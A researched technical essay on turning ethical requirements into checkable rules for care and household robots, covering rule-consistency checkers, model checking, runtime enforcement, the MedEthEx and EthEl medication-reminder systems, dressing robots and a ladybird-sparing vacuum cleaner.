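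It makes sense to remove conflicts before looking for insufficiency. If the rules contradict each other in some situation, no trace in L(R) contains that situation, so the search misses any harm that arises there. In the extreme case, a set of rules that nobody could obey would appear to prevent every harm on the list.

Feng and colleagues tried the tool on nine case studies, including care robots, drones that detect tree disease and factory robots. Eight people wrote 233 rules between them, and the analysis found 62 faults, or about one for every four rules. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the tool, also reports eight participants and 233 rules, but only 40 faults. Two of the participants were engineers, and the other six came from medicine, safety analysis, law, psychology, philosophy and ethics. Even on the lower count, there was about one fault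 for every six rules these specialists wrote.

The participants had trouble with the tool's reports, which gave the value of every measure at every moment, with an average of 25 measures per case study. Kolyakov and colleagues therefore cut the reports down to the relevant measures, which reduced the number for the ALMI conflict from 15 to three. They tested the new version with four people, and all four understood and resolved faults faster. But each person worked on different case studies with the two versions, and the new one also completed code automatically, so it is hard to tell how much the shorter reports helped.

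### Turning rules into a program

A robot can also use the rules to work out what it ought to do at a given moment. For this purpose, Troquard and colleagues translate them into classical logic. Let a mean that the user asks the robot to open the curtains, d that she is dressed, and h that she is highly distressed. The robot's possible duties are o (open the curtains), n (do not open them) and s (tell her why not). The curtain rule then becomes

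(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o).

When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them if she is dressed. If she is undressed, it leaves them closed and explains why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

Troquard and colleagues also write the rule in Prolog and Answer Set Programming, languages in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives what follows. Their program takes facts about the user and returns the robot's duties, which another part of the robot can use to plan its actions. Deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given duty is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large rule set. A few dozen short rules are unlikely to cause difficulty in practice.

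The treatment of missing information matters more. These programs treat the user as "not dressed" whenever they have no record that she is dressed. If the camera fails, the robot keeps the curtains closed unless she is highly distressed, which is a fairly harmless mistake. If the original R3 were programmed in the same style, the robot would treat a broken microphone as a refusal and would not call, even if the user was asking it to. Under the repaired rule it would call, because it would have no record of a response.

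This translation leaves out time limits, so it can't represent the two minutes in which R2 and R3 conflict. It also uses unrelated symbols, o and n, for the duty to open the curtains and the duty not to. If two rules produced both duties at once, the logic would show no contradiction unless someone added a statement that o and n exclude each other.

### Language models as drafting aids

The checkers have the same difficulty with names, which they treat as arbitrary labels. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) give the example of a low battery that triggers two rules, one to mute notifications and one to send the user a warning. The checker finds no conflict because nothing in the rules connects muting notifications with sending a warning, though most people would see immediately that a robot can't do both at the same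 time.

Feng and colleagues used a language model to suggest such connections. They gave it the names of the events and measures, defined each type of relation, and asked it to justify each verdict before giving it. A logical filter then removed suggestions that contradicted each other, and people reviewed the rest. Over the nine case studies, this produced 103 relations. A panel of an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist accepted 53 of them. For a self-driving car, the panel rejected 19 of 25.

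The accepted relations revealed 13 new faults, six of them vacuous conflicts and seven redundancies. Nine of the 13 were in the rule set for a robot that assesses patients in an emergency department. An assistant that is wrong half the time can still be useful here, because people could review each case in four to 30 minutes and discard the bad suggestions. The experiment used ChatGPT in 2024, so the error rate is a poor guide to current models.

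The study also compared ways of writing the rules for Casper, a robot that supports people with dementia at home. A lawyer and a doctor went through the robot's capabilities systematically, wrote 57 rules and checked them by hand. Automated analysis later found 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies, a total of 36 faults, although the text gives 34. Of the conflicts, 22 were vacuous, meaning that triggering one of those rules would always lead to a violation. A philosopher and a psychologist used the full process, including the checker, for the same robot. They ended with 26 rules and no faults, but resolving the faults took at least twice as long.

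All these participants were co-authors of the paper, and the two pairs differed in their professions as well as their tools. A short rule set is also easier to keep consistent. The philosopher and the psychologist used no set method to write rules for a medical phone app, and their 19 rules had no conflicts, partly because they covered fewer of the app's capabilities. A rule set may therefore have no faults only because it leaves a lot out.

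In this study the language model only suggested relations, and people repaired the rules. Calinescu and colleagues mention a tool from 2025 that uses a language model to help people debug and resolve faults. A suggested repair needs as much scrutiny as a new rule. For example, a model could remove the clash between R2 and R3 by deleting the exception for a user who refuses. The shorter rules would pass every check unless somebody had listed "calls for help against the user's wishes" as an undesirable behaviour.

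### Who writes the list of concerns?

A rule set that passes every test can be obeyed in full in every situation that the rules can describe. It allows each listed purpose (a desirable behaviour) in at least one course of events, and a robot that obeys it can't do anything on the list of concerns (undesirable behaviours). The Casper trial suggests that people don't reliably arrive at such a rule set by reading through the rules. The tests don't show that a particular robot obeys the rules, which has to be shown separately.

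The result of the check depends heavily on how the lists are worded. The checker flagged the original R3 as over-restrictive because the robot's purposes included calling for help for an unresponsive person on the floor. If the entry had been "call for help when somebody has fallen", R3 would have passed, because the robot can do that whenever the user agrees. The checker could detect the problem only because somebody had already thought of the unconscious user.

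Hazard workshops are one source of such entries. Menon and colleagues' participants thought of a user who comes to believe she is lonely after the robot repeatedly offers her company. Adding this to the list of concerns would mean expressing it in events and measures. The robot's offers are easy to count, but it is much harder to measure whether they have changed what she believes about herself. A designer might settle for a daily limit on offers, but this is another proxy and may fail as humanAssents did.

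Calinescu and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell when a rule set is sufficient. They quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance, and call for formal criteria for deciding when to stop adding rules. In the trial by Feng and colleagues, the process ended when participants had resolved the known faults and judged their rules comprehensive.

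## Can a robot be shown to obey such rules?

A robot may not follow a set of rules even if the rules are consistent, because its software has its own priorities and delays. Engineers can check a model of the robot against the rules before anyone uses the robot (model checking). They can also add software that applies the rules while the robot works (runtime enforcement).

### Searching every possible run

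A model of the robot consists of the states it can be in and the steps between those states. One state might be "fetching pasta, user standing, one minute after mealtime". Engineers then write a property, a statement that should hold in every run, such as "after a fall, the robot calls for help within four minutes". A program starts from the initial state and follows every possible step until it finds no new states. If the property holds on every path, the program has proved it for the model. Otherwise, it prints a path on which the property fails, called a counterexample.

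Testing shows only how a robot behaves in the runs tried. Twenty yes-or-no sensors have more than a million combinations of readings, and a fault may appear in only one of them. An exhaustive search can cover every combination, but it needs a written model, which a learned controller usually lacks.

Calinescu and colleagues give an example based on ALMI, the home-care robot with rules about falls and fires. They imagine engineers who have accidentally made the robot give its current task priority over an emergency. The engineers draw the design in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software. A tool translates the diagram into the notation used for the rules and compares the two. It finds this counterexample:

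1. Mealtime arrives, the user isn't busy, and the robot tells her that it is time to eat.
2. A minute later, the robot starts fetching ingredients, and she falls.
3. Three minutes pass before the robot abandons the fetching.
4. Two more minutes pass, she agrees to a call, and the robot calls emergency support.

The call comes five minutes after the fall, one minute too late. A tester who staged the fall while the robot was idle would have missed the fault, because the robot normally responds at once. After the engineers correct the design and it passes, existing tools can generate the robot's code from the diagram.

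This check used the original rule about falls. A robot that obeyed that rule would break the repaired one whenever its user lost consciousness, so engineers have to check the robot again each time they repair a rule.

### What the Care-O-bot proofs left out

Earlier work on a real home assistant shows how much a proof depends on the model. Care-O-bot is a mobile robot with an arm and a tray, designed as a kind of butler. Researchers used it in Hertfordshire's Robot House, which has more than 50 sensors. A database of 31 default rules determined the robot's next action, such as answering the doorbell or reminding the resident about her medicine.

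Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2014), in *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*, translated these rules into a model. They added a simulated resident who, between noon and 6 pm, could repeatedly choose one of five actions or do nothing. They then checked four properties:

- If the resident sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
- If she sends it to the sofa, it eventually goes there.
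- If she is sitting on the sofa with the television on, it eventually comes and asks whether she wants to watch together.
- At 5 pm, it comes to believe that her medicine is due.

All four held. Each search covered at least 650,000 states and took about 20 to 30 seconds on a laptop.

Later that year, Dixon, Webster and colleagues modelled the same rules in more detail in *The fridge door is open* and could not prove any of the four properties. The earlier model had assumed that the doorbell never rang and that events triggered only one behaviour at a time. In the new model, the doorbell and other sensors could change at any moment, and an urgent behaviour could interrupt a less urgent one. Checking the doorbell had a priority of 80, while going to the kitchen had a priority of 40 and was interruptible, so a robot on its way to the kitchen could turn back to deal with the door and never arrive.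 The medicine reminder, with a priority of 50, could also be interrupted by the doorbell.

Dixon and colleagues checked seven properties of their own. As they had expected, three held and four failed. They proved, for example, that the robot always completes its warning about an open fridge door once it has started, because nothing can interrupt that behaviour. But they could not prove that an open fridge door always leads to a warning, since the robot may be dealing with something more urgent.

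Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015), in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, improved the simulated resident instead. One person lived in the house for about four and a half days while sensors recorded their activities in a log of 569 entries. One version of the model replayed 21 hours of the log exactly. Another let the resident choose freely among 26 activities, and a third used 133 combinations of overlapping activities, such as sitting in the dining area, eating and taking medicine. The four properties held in every version. The largest searches covered more than four million states and took almost 15 minutes.

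This is better evidence than the original proof, but all the recorded activities came from one person living alone for less than a week. The model used by Dixon and colleagues has the opposite weakness, because its sensors can behave in ways that they never would in a real house. This weakness is safer because an engineer can read an unrealistic counterexample and dismiss it, whereas a model that leaves out the doorbell cannot produce a counterexample that involves it.

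Residents could also add behaviours to the database. Webster and colleagues give the example "remind me to take my medicine at 10pm". They say the system would have to check that an addition did not violate the existing rules. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), which still uses Care-O-bot as a case study, reports that the researchers provided verification support for user-defined behaviours.

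### Applying the rules while the robot works

Software can also watch the robot in use. Runtime verification checks what happens against a specification, and *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) applies it to a robot that helps people dress. Runtime enforcement goes further and changes what the robot does. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* describes an enforcement system called SLEEC@run.time, which repeats four steps:

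1. Monitor: the software reads the sensors and converts the readings into the conditions that the rules use, such as "the user is not exercising".
2. Analyse: it works out which rules apply under those conditions.
3. Plan: it produces a list of obligations, such as "alert the nurse".
4. Execute: it turns each obligation into tasks, which the robot carries out ahead of its other plans.

The rules take the form of an abstract state machine, a mathematical description of states and updates that a computer can run directly. The engineers can therefore analyse the same rule model that later controls the robot. They can also add statements that must always hold, for example that the robot never has a duty to open a door and a duty to close it at the same time.

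An administrator changes the rules by uploading a new model to the server while the robot is in use. A care home could add a resident's preference this way without changing the robot's control software. But a proof about the old rules doesn't cover the new ones, so the new model has to go through the same analysis before the upload.

The test scenario has nine rules and is set in a rehabilitation centre, where a humanoid robot helps patients with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet. The researchers generated 750 random combinations of conditions and used the rules to work out which obligations should apply. The software produced the expected result every time. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most, which is fast enough for encouraging a patient or calling a nurse. Doubling the number of clauses in the rule model roughly quadrupled its processing time, but this matters only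 for much larger rule sets.

These 750 successful tests checked the software against the rules, so they couldn't reveal a bad rule. One of the nine rules covers a patient who stops exercising. By default, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If she has done too few repetitions, it encourages her. If it has already encouraged her, it asks what she wants to do, and if she also has a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. Each exception applies only if the one before it does, so a patient who completes her repetitions but hurts her knee gets the next exercise, and this would pass the test. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* explains that this order is meant to avoid needless interruptions, and leaves severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary control software. That division of work may be sensible, but the tests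 don't provide evidence for it.

The researchers also supplied the conditions artificially instead of using the robot's perception. The tests ran on a TurtleBot, a small mobile robot, with the enforcement software on a separate workstation. The researchers then tried the exercise rule on a real ARI robot, which responded correctly. The prototype on ARI did not implement time limits, so this trial did not test the one-minute wait.

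### Predicting consequences instead

SLEEC@run.time compares present conditions with written rules, whereas an earlier robot chose its actions by predicting what would happen next. In *Towards an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield, Blum and Liu gave a small robot an internal simulator, called a consequence engine. The robot had to reach a goal in an arena containing a dangerous area, called the hole. Other small robots, standing in for humans, moved towards the hole.

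According to Robohub's *on internal models consequence engines and popperian creatures*, the engine could simulate about 30 next actions every half second. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, explain that it scored each one using a weighted sum based on distance to the goal, danger to the robot, danger to the "humans" and how close the robot would come to them. Normally the robot kept its distance from the "humans". If a "human", which was another robot, was heading for the hole, the robot could move into its path so that its collision avoidance turned it away.

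The robot sometimes dithered when two "humans" needed rescue. Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, explains that the programmers had given it no way to decide which to save first. A rule such as "go to the nearer one and don't switch" would end the dithering and determine what the robot does, but somebody would still have to justify saving the nearer one first.

The consequence engine can handle arrangements of people and hazards that nobody listed, if its simulator predicts them well. A written rule is easier to check, because an engineer can tell from the text when it applies. Dennis and colleagues therefore replaced the weighted score with logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and who suffered it, which made the engine easier to verify. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes this work and a later version of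 the engine for Nao, a humanoid robot.

Verification would not have made the robot's preferences right. Sharkey describes a later experiment in which Vanderelst and Winfield programmed one version of a robot to help another robot find the correct target, and a second version to send it to the wrong one. A model checker could prove that the second version always deceives. In *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, Winfield (2014) denied that the original robot was ethical "in any formal sense", though he thought that even minimally ethical robots could be useful.

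### What a proof assumes about perception

In their 2015 paper, Webster and colleagues assume "complete sensor accuracy". Their properties concern what the robot believes. The kitchen property requires that if the robot believes the resident has sent it to the kitchen, it will eventually believe that it is there. A robot with a faulty position estimate could satisfy this property while in the hall.

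The following invented illustration shows how such errors affect ALMI's repaired rule, which forbids a call for one minute if a responsive user refuses help. Suppose that fall detection catches 95 of 100 falls and that the robot reads a refusal correctly in 90 of 100 cases. If the errors are independent, the robot applies the rule correctly in

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855,

or about 86 of 100 refusals, even if its software follows the rule perfectly.

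In 1,000 falls after which the user refuses help, the robot would miss 50. Of the 950 it detects, it would misread the refusal in 95. Whether it mistakes her "no" for a "yes" or for silence, under the repaired rule it would make a call she has refused. The 50 missed falls do no harm here, because the robot makes no call and she didn't want one. But if 1,000 falls left the user unconscious, the same detector would miss 50 of them, and those users would be left on the floor without help.

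The assumption of independence makes little difference to the total. If the two success rates are right, the robot gets both steps right in between 85 and 90 of 100 cases, however the errors are related. The source of the rates is a more serious concern, because a speech recogniser that works for 90 of 100 people sitting in a quiet room may do much worse with somebody lying face down near a loud television.

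### From the rule to the code

A robot with perfect sensors can still fail to follow a rule if the programmers implement something slightly different. Calinescu and colleagues' description of ALMI's software contains an example. They say that after a fall, a guardrail (a runtime check on the robot's actions) prevents an emergency call unless the user assents or there is a higher-priority event such as a smoke alarm. The guardrail as described omits the rule's condition that the user must be responsive and its one-minute limit on the ban.

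A programmer who followed that description literally would bring back the fault that the repair removed. The result would be worse than under the original rule, whose ban at least ended after four minutes. The sentence may only loosely summarise correct software, but programmers often work from summaries.

The Care-O-bot work contains a similar change of meaning. Webster and colleagues started with the requirement that the robot remind the resident to take her medicine at 5 pm, but they checked only that the robot will come to believe that the medicine is due. A robot could hold that belief and say nothing. Yet the 2015 paper later describes the result as showing that the robot will always remind her.

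Even a simple condition can change slightly when it is written as code. One SLEEC@run.time rule applies when a room is "too warm". The code counts 26 °C as too warm, but the comment beside it says "above 26 Celsius", which excludes exactly 26 °C. Hardly anyone would care about this difference, but a similar error in a blood-sugar limit could matter.

Calinescu and colleagues also point out that consent may last for days or weeks, while a robot's software makes decisions in fractions of a second. If a user refuses help after a fall on Monday, the programmers have to decide whether her refusal still counts after another fall on Tuesday. ALMI's humanAssents measure has a value whenever the software reads it, but the rule doesn't specify when the robot should ask again.

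Automatic translation can prevent some of these mistakes. Generating code from a verified RoboChart diagram gives programmers one fewer chance to forget a condition, and SLEEC@run.time avoids that step by running the rule model directly. People still have to decide which sensor readings count as "responsive" or "too warm", and which movements and words fulfil an obligation. A good test suite would therefore cover the case of the unconscious user in a trial of the finished robot, as well as in the check of its rules.

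### Living with the remaining errors

Engineers can use probabilistic model checking to assess a robot even when its sensors are imperfect. The method attaches probabilities to the steps in a model and calculates how likely the robot is to meet a requirement. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (2016) uses it for a home robot that has to serve a person within a time limit, recharge its battery and avoid collisions. Engineers could include a fall detector's error rate in the same way and replace the requirement "the robot always calls" with "the robot calls in at least 95 of 100 falls".

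The team would first have to measure how often the detector misses a fall. Suppose it catches 300 staged falls in a row. If it missed one fall in 100 on average, the chance of catching all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team could therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the detector misses no more than 1% of falls like those in the test. If healthy volunteers staged the falls on gym mats, the claim might not hold for a frail woman who slides slowly off her bed.

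When the robot is uncertain, it can fall back on a cautious default. At mealtimes, one SLEEC@run.time rule requires the robot to wake a sleeping patient gently and to alert a nurse if the patient is still asleep after five minutes. ALMI's repaired rule similarly treats silence after a fall as a reason to call for help. A default that helps some people can burden others. If ALMI treats every unclear answer as silence, it will help more people who can't speak, but it will also call emergency support for more people who mumbled "no". Repeating the question would reduce unwanted calls, although the same loud television might drown out both answers. Designers can use error rates to estimate how many people each default would affect, but not to determine how many unwanted calls are acceptable for each person helped.

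Errors that appear only in use require monitoring in the field. Webster and colleagues recommend simulation and trials with real users alongside formal proofs. Their replay of the 21-hour log also offers a way to check the model, which would be wrong if the real Care-O-bot had behaved differently during those hours. SLEEC@run.time keeps logs that people can inspect for a similar purpose. But a robot's log records only what the robot detected, so the operator needs another source, such as a pendant alarm or a daily call from the user's family, to find falls the robot missed.

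## What has been achieved in defined clinical and domestic tasks?

Researchers have put ethical requirements into a form that a machine can apply in three defined tasks: reminding patients about medicine, helping people dress and vacuuming floors. For medicine reminders, a program learned a principle from cases that ethicists had judged. Lawyers and ethicists helped write the rules for dressing, and a single designer drew a decision tree for vacuuming.

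### Reminding a patient to take medicine

A patient who skips a tablet may have forgotten it or decided against it. A reminder robot therefore has to prevent harm from missed doses without overriding a decision that is the patient's to make. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, began with software that only gave advice. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program for one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

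MedEthEx followed an earlier program by the same researchers that added up the pleasure and displeasure each action would cause. They gave up that approach because it could justify violating one person's rights to benefit others. MedEthEx instead uses three prima facie duties from medical ethics, which are to prevent harm, improve the patient's life and respect autonomy. A prima facie duty holds unless a stronger one overrides it.

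An ethicist scores each action on each duty, from +2 (fully satisfied) to −2 (seriously violated). Accepting a patient's refusal scores −2 on harm if severe, preventable harm will probably follow. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 on autonomy if the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands her situation, is under no outside pressure, and isn't deciding out of pain, confusion or irrational fear.

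The researchers trained the program on four cases. The table gives the score for trying again minus the score for accepting.

| The refusal | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | +4 | +4 | −3 | Accept |
| A patient with a passing virus refuses a drug for the symptoms because of a false rumour | 0 | +2 | −2 | Accept |
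| A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself he is healthy | +2 | +2 | −2 | Try again |
| A depressed patient refuses simple surgery on a facial growth that has ruined his social life | 0 | +4 | −2 | Try again |

Anderson and colleagues say that fixed weights can't express how the duties relate, and two cases in the table support this. Suppose we score an action by multiplying each duty's value by a fixed weight and adding the results, where H, B and A are the weights of harm, benefit and autonomy. The cancer case requires 2H + 2B > 2A, so H + B must be greater than A. The antibiotic case requires 4H + 4B < 3A, so H + B must also be less than three quarters of A, which is impossible if the weights are positive.

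The program instead used inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that looks for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The negative examples were the same four cases with the two actions swapped. Writing ΔH, ΔB and ΔA for the scores of one action minus those of the other, the program learned that the first action is preferable if at least one of these lines is true:

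- ΔA ≥ 3
- ΔH ≥ −1, ΔB ≥ −3 and ΔA ≥ −1
- ΔH ≥ 1 and ΔA ≥ −2
- ΔB ≥ 3 and ΔA ≥ −2

In words, the health worker should try again if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or forgo a large benefit. Otherwise she should accept it.

Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy make 18 possible cases. The principle recommends accepting the refusal in 11 of them and trying again in seven. Anderson and colleagues report that it gives the right answer in all 14 cases they hadn't trained it on. They took the right answers from the work of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the ethicist on their team. The result therefore shows that a short principle can reproduce one fairly settled body of medical opinion, but someone who rejects that opinion has no reason to accept the principle.

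The principle also does not extend safely beyond the 18 cases. Suppose one action is better than another by a single point on all three duties. The second line of the principle then holds for the better action, but also for the worse one, whose differences are all −1, so the principle ranks each action as preferable to the other. Differences this small never arise in the original dilemma, but they could if a robot used finer scores. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the learned principle are speculative, and expect to revise it when new cases contradict it.

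The verdicts also depend on limiting the choice to two actions. The patient who believes a false rumour is refusing a drug that would do him little good, so the doctor shouldn't press him. But most doctors would tell him the rumour is false and then leave the decision to him.

### From advice to a robot's decision

The Andersons' next system, EthEl, applied a machine-learned principle to eldercare. Sharkey describes a version that runs on the humanoid robot Nao and decides whether to remind a patient to take medication and whether to report a missed dose to an overseer. In Scientific American, the Andersons presented their reminder robot as a first demonstration of a machine that makes such decisions.

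In this invented example, a robot uses scores of this kind to decide when to wait, remind or notify. A patient is due to take a heart tablet at eight but says "later". Missing the tablet will do severe harm after eight hours, and the expected harm grows steadily until then. After t hours, waiting scores −t/4 on harm and reminding scores +t/4, a difference of t/2. Reminding scores −1 on autonomy and waiting scores +1, so ΔA is −2. Under the third line of the MedEthEx principle, a second reminder becomes preferable when t/2 reaches 1, at ten o'clock.

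Calling a nurse is more intrusive, so suppose the designers require a difference of 3 on harm before the robot does it. The robot then reminds the patient at ten and calls the nurse at two in the afternoon if the patient still hasn't taken the tablet. If the doctor had entered four hours instead of eight, the robot would remind the patient at nine and call the nurse at eleven. For a vitamin that the patient could skip with no harm and only a small loss of benefit, the robot would never repeat the reminder.

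If the patient's refusal is fully autonomous, however, waiting scores +2 on autonomy, ΔA falls to −3, and no amount of harm justifies another reminder. The robot therefore has to determine whether a refusal is fully autonomous. MedEthEx could leave that judgement to a health worker who had talked to the patient, which Anderson and colleagues give as one reason for starting with an adviser. A robot that hears "no" has much less information. The problem will be common, since Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* puts the share of Americans aged 65 and over with mild cognitive impairment at nearly 22%.

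*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) describes a later eldercare robot with more actions to choose from. It has six actions, seven duties and ten perceptions, such as "low battery" and "refused medication". Its software scores every action on every duty and uses a principle to pick the best action. The table shows the paper's worked example, leaving out three duties on which every action scores zero. The last column gives the total for each row.

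| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Do good | Respect autonomy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Remind | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Engage the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The robot reminds the patient. Simple addition would have left three actions tied, and the principle breaks the tie by ranking a kept commitment above an equal gain in battery charge or in good done. The example is easy, though, because no harm is at stake yet and the patient hasn't refused anything, so the conflict that MedEthEx was built for doesn't arise.

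Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report running the Andersons' decision method on a simulated robot and a real one. Sharkey counts it as a strength that the method has worked on a real robot, but finds the range of decisions "disappointingly limited".

### Helping someone dress

A dressing robot touches its user and sees her undressed, so it raises questions of privacy and consent that a reminder robot can mostly avoid. The Normative Requirements Repository describes one such robot in *DressAssist*. The robot handles clothes, tracks the user's posture and limbs with several cameras, and communicates with her by voice and touch screen. She wears a smartwatch that detects falls. The robot's cameras and microphones can also monitor her well-being by detecting distress in her face and speech.

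The robot needs to see the user's arms to dress her, so the privacy requirement can't forbid filming her undressed. The designers have to specify what else may happen to the images and who else may see her. The curtain rule discussed earlier covers who else may see her. A tester can check it with four trials, one for each combination of dressed or undressed and distressed or calm. The robot should refuse to open the curtains only when the user is undressed and calm.

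Consent matters when the robot may need to call for help. A fall rule like ALMI's also suits this robot, since the smartwatch can trigger it and the microphone can pick up the user's answer. Distress is the hardest of the three to detect. Designers can express it in the rule language as a scale, such as low, medium and high, and choose the level at which it outweighs privacy. A tester can confirm that the robot opens the curtains at "high", but somebody has to ask the user whether "high" matches what she feels.

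Getir Yaman and colleagues used an assistive-dressing robot as one of their two case studies. Lawyers and ethicists helped to identify the robot's rules, and the team checked the rules and a formal model of the robot, as they had for the firefighting drone. Such checks can't show how often the cameras mistake a half-dressed person for a dressed one, or whether users feel that the robot respects them.

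The language also lets designers leave a constant's value unset until installation. The constant can represent a user's preference, such as how long the robot should keep trying with a difficult sleeve before it calls a carer. One rule set can then serve people with different preferences, provided that the designers anticipated which preferences would differ.

Withdrawn consent is hard to write as a rule. An obvious rule, "when StopRequested then HoldStill within 1 second", would leave a user cold, exposed and possibly stuck if she stopped the robot with her arm halfway into a sleeve. The designers could add "unless armInSleeve then FreeArm", but then the robot would keep handling her after she had told it to stop. The robot can ask which she prefers, as a human carer would, but the designers still have to decide what it does while it waits for an answer.

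### Sparing a ladybird

Stopping is much less trouble for a vacuum cleaner. An ordinary robot vacuum sucks up beetles along with crumbs, and many people think it is wrong to kill harmless animals needlessly. *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) applies this view in a design for a robot vacuum that spares ladybirds.

The robot vacuum detects ladybirds in three steps. A colour sensor detects red or yellow, pattern recognition identifies the spots, and image recognition checks the whole animal. Bendel combines them because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots. The robot then uses a decision tree to determine whether something is in its path, whether it is an animal, and how big it is. A cat is too large for the suction to hurt, but for a ladybird the robot stops and, if necessary, tells the user.

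Bendel annotates each branch of the tree with its reasons, which may concern morality, economics or safe operation. A manufacturer could print these notes in the manual, so that a buyer knows what the robot will spare and why. Some buyers want their vacuum cleaner to remove spiders, and Bendel would offer them a different version. He argues that in a private home the owner's own morality can decide such matters, because the robot only does what the owner would have done. He also considers a separate container from which the owner could release the insects outside. This would let the robot keep cleaning, but it might injure the insects.

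The paper presents a design and announces a student project to build a prototype, so it contains no test results. One could easily test the robot by putting dead ladybirds, red beads and pizza crumbs on a floor and counting what it sucks up.

Even a mediocre detector might be good enough. Suppose that in a year the robot meets 20 ladybirds and 5,000 red crumbs, recognises 95% of the ladybirds and mistakes 1% of the crumbs for ladybirds. It stops for 19 ladybirds and 50 crumbs. Almost three quarters of its stops are mistakes, but each one only takes a moment of someone's attention or leaves a small patch of floor dirty. An ambulance service would soon lose patience with an emergency-call robot that had the same record.

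### Evidence from everyday use

Robots with some of these functions are already used outside the laboratory. Berlinger (2026) describes ElliQ, a home companion robot that looks like a desk lamp with a touch screen beside it. It can keep track of a user's medicines, notify a caregiver if she feels unwell and offer to set up a call. It cannot access or manage her financial data, even if she asks.

The limit on financial data works like the removal of RoboTed's child minder. A robot without access to a bank account doesn't have to tell a genuine request from a confused one, or from one that a dishonest visitor has prompted. But a user with poor eyesight then gets no help with her bills.

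A list of functions is evidence of what a robot can do, but not of whether users wanted the notifications or agreed to them. The assessment of the hospital disinfection robot involved a real radiology department, but it didn't measure whether patients were better off.

The choice of outcome measure would matter a great deal in a study of a reminder robot. If patients on one ward took 85% of their doses when nurses reminded them and 95% when a robot did, the robot might have helped forgetful patients or pestered unwilling ones until they gave in. Counting only tablets wouldn't show which had happened. Researchers would also have to record refusals, ask patients afterwards whether they had felt free to say no, and check how many calls to the nurse were justified.

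### What made these tasks manageable

An ethical requirement fits the safety cycle if somebody can name the harm, the robot can detect the relevant facts, people agree on the response and a tester can check it. The three tasks meet these conditions largely because of the circumstances in which each robot works. The robot has few actions, so a tester can try them all. Its user is known, so its readings have a clear meaning. A profession, or the owner in the vacuum cleaner's case, has already ranked the values, and a person is available to handle the remaining cases. Each task becomes much harder when one of these circumstances changes.

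Adding actions increases the number of comparisons and scores a robot needs. MedEthEx compares two actions, which make one pair. The later eldercare robot has six, which make 15 pairs, and a household robot with 40 would have 780. Ten yes-or-no perceptions allow up to 1,024 situations, and scoring six actions on seven duties takes 42 numbers for each situation. Many of these situations can't occur, and software can calculate the scores by rule, but somebody has to write and check those rules. A patient can also request an action that the robot doesn't have. If she tells the eldercare robot to throw the tablet away so that the nurse won't see it, none of its six actions fits.

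**Unknown users.** How well the dressing robot detects distress depends on the user's face. After a stroke, a woman's face may hardly move when she is frightened, and software trained on other faces may rate her as calm. If she has lent her smartwatch to her husband, the robot will respond to his falls.

A robot that serves several people also has duties that a robot for one person can ignore. In *Scientific American*, the Andersons imagine two care-home residents who both want the television remote. The robot gives it to the one who missed her programme the day before, and explains that this is fair. They describe the scene as still theoretical. MedEthEx leaves out justice, the fourth principle of the medical ethics it draws on, because its dilemma concerns only one patient.

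The values involved have no settled ranking. In a hospital, a nurse oversees the robot and hears about a refused tablet. She already has access to the patient's record and a duty to keep it confidential. At home, the overseer may be a daughter who bought the robot, and the patient might not mind her doctor knowing but mind very much if her daughter did. In the later robot's worked example, the "notify" action scores −2 on autonomy but doesn't specify who receives the message.

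*Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes GenEth, a program that builds principles in a dialogue with ethicists. If the ethicists approve of telling the nurse but not the daughter, and the two cases have identical scores, GenEth reports a contradiction, which shows that the scores leave something out. The ethicists then have to add a feature, such as confidentiality, or use a finer scale. This works as long as they agree about the two cases.

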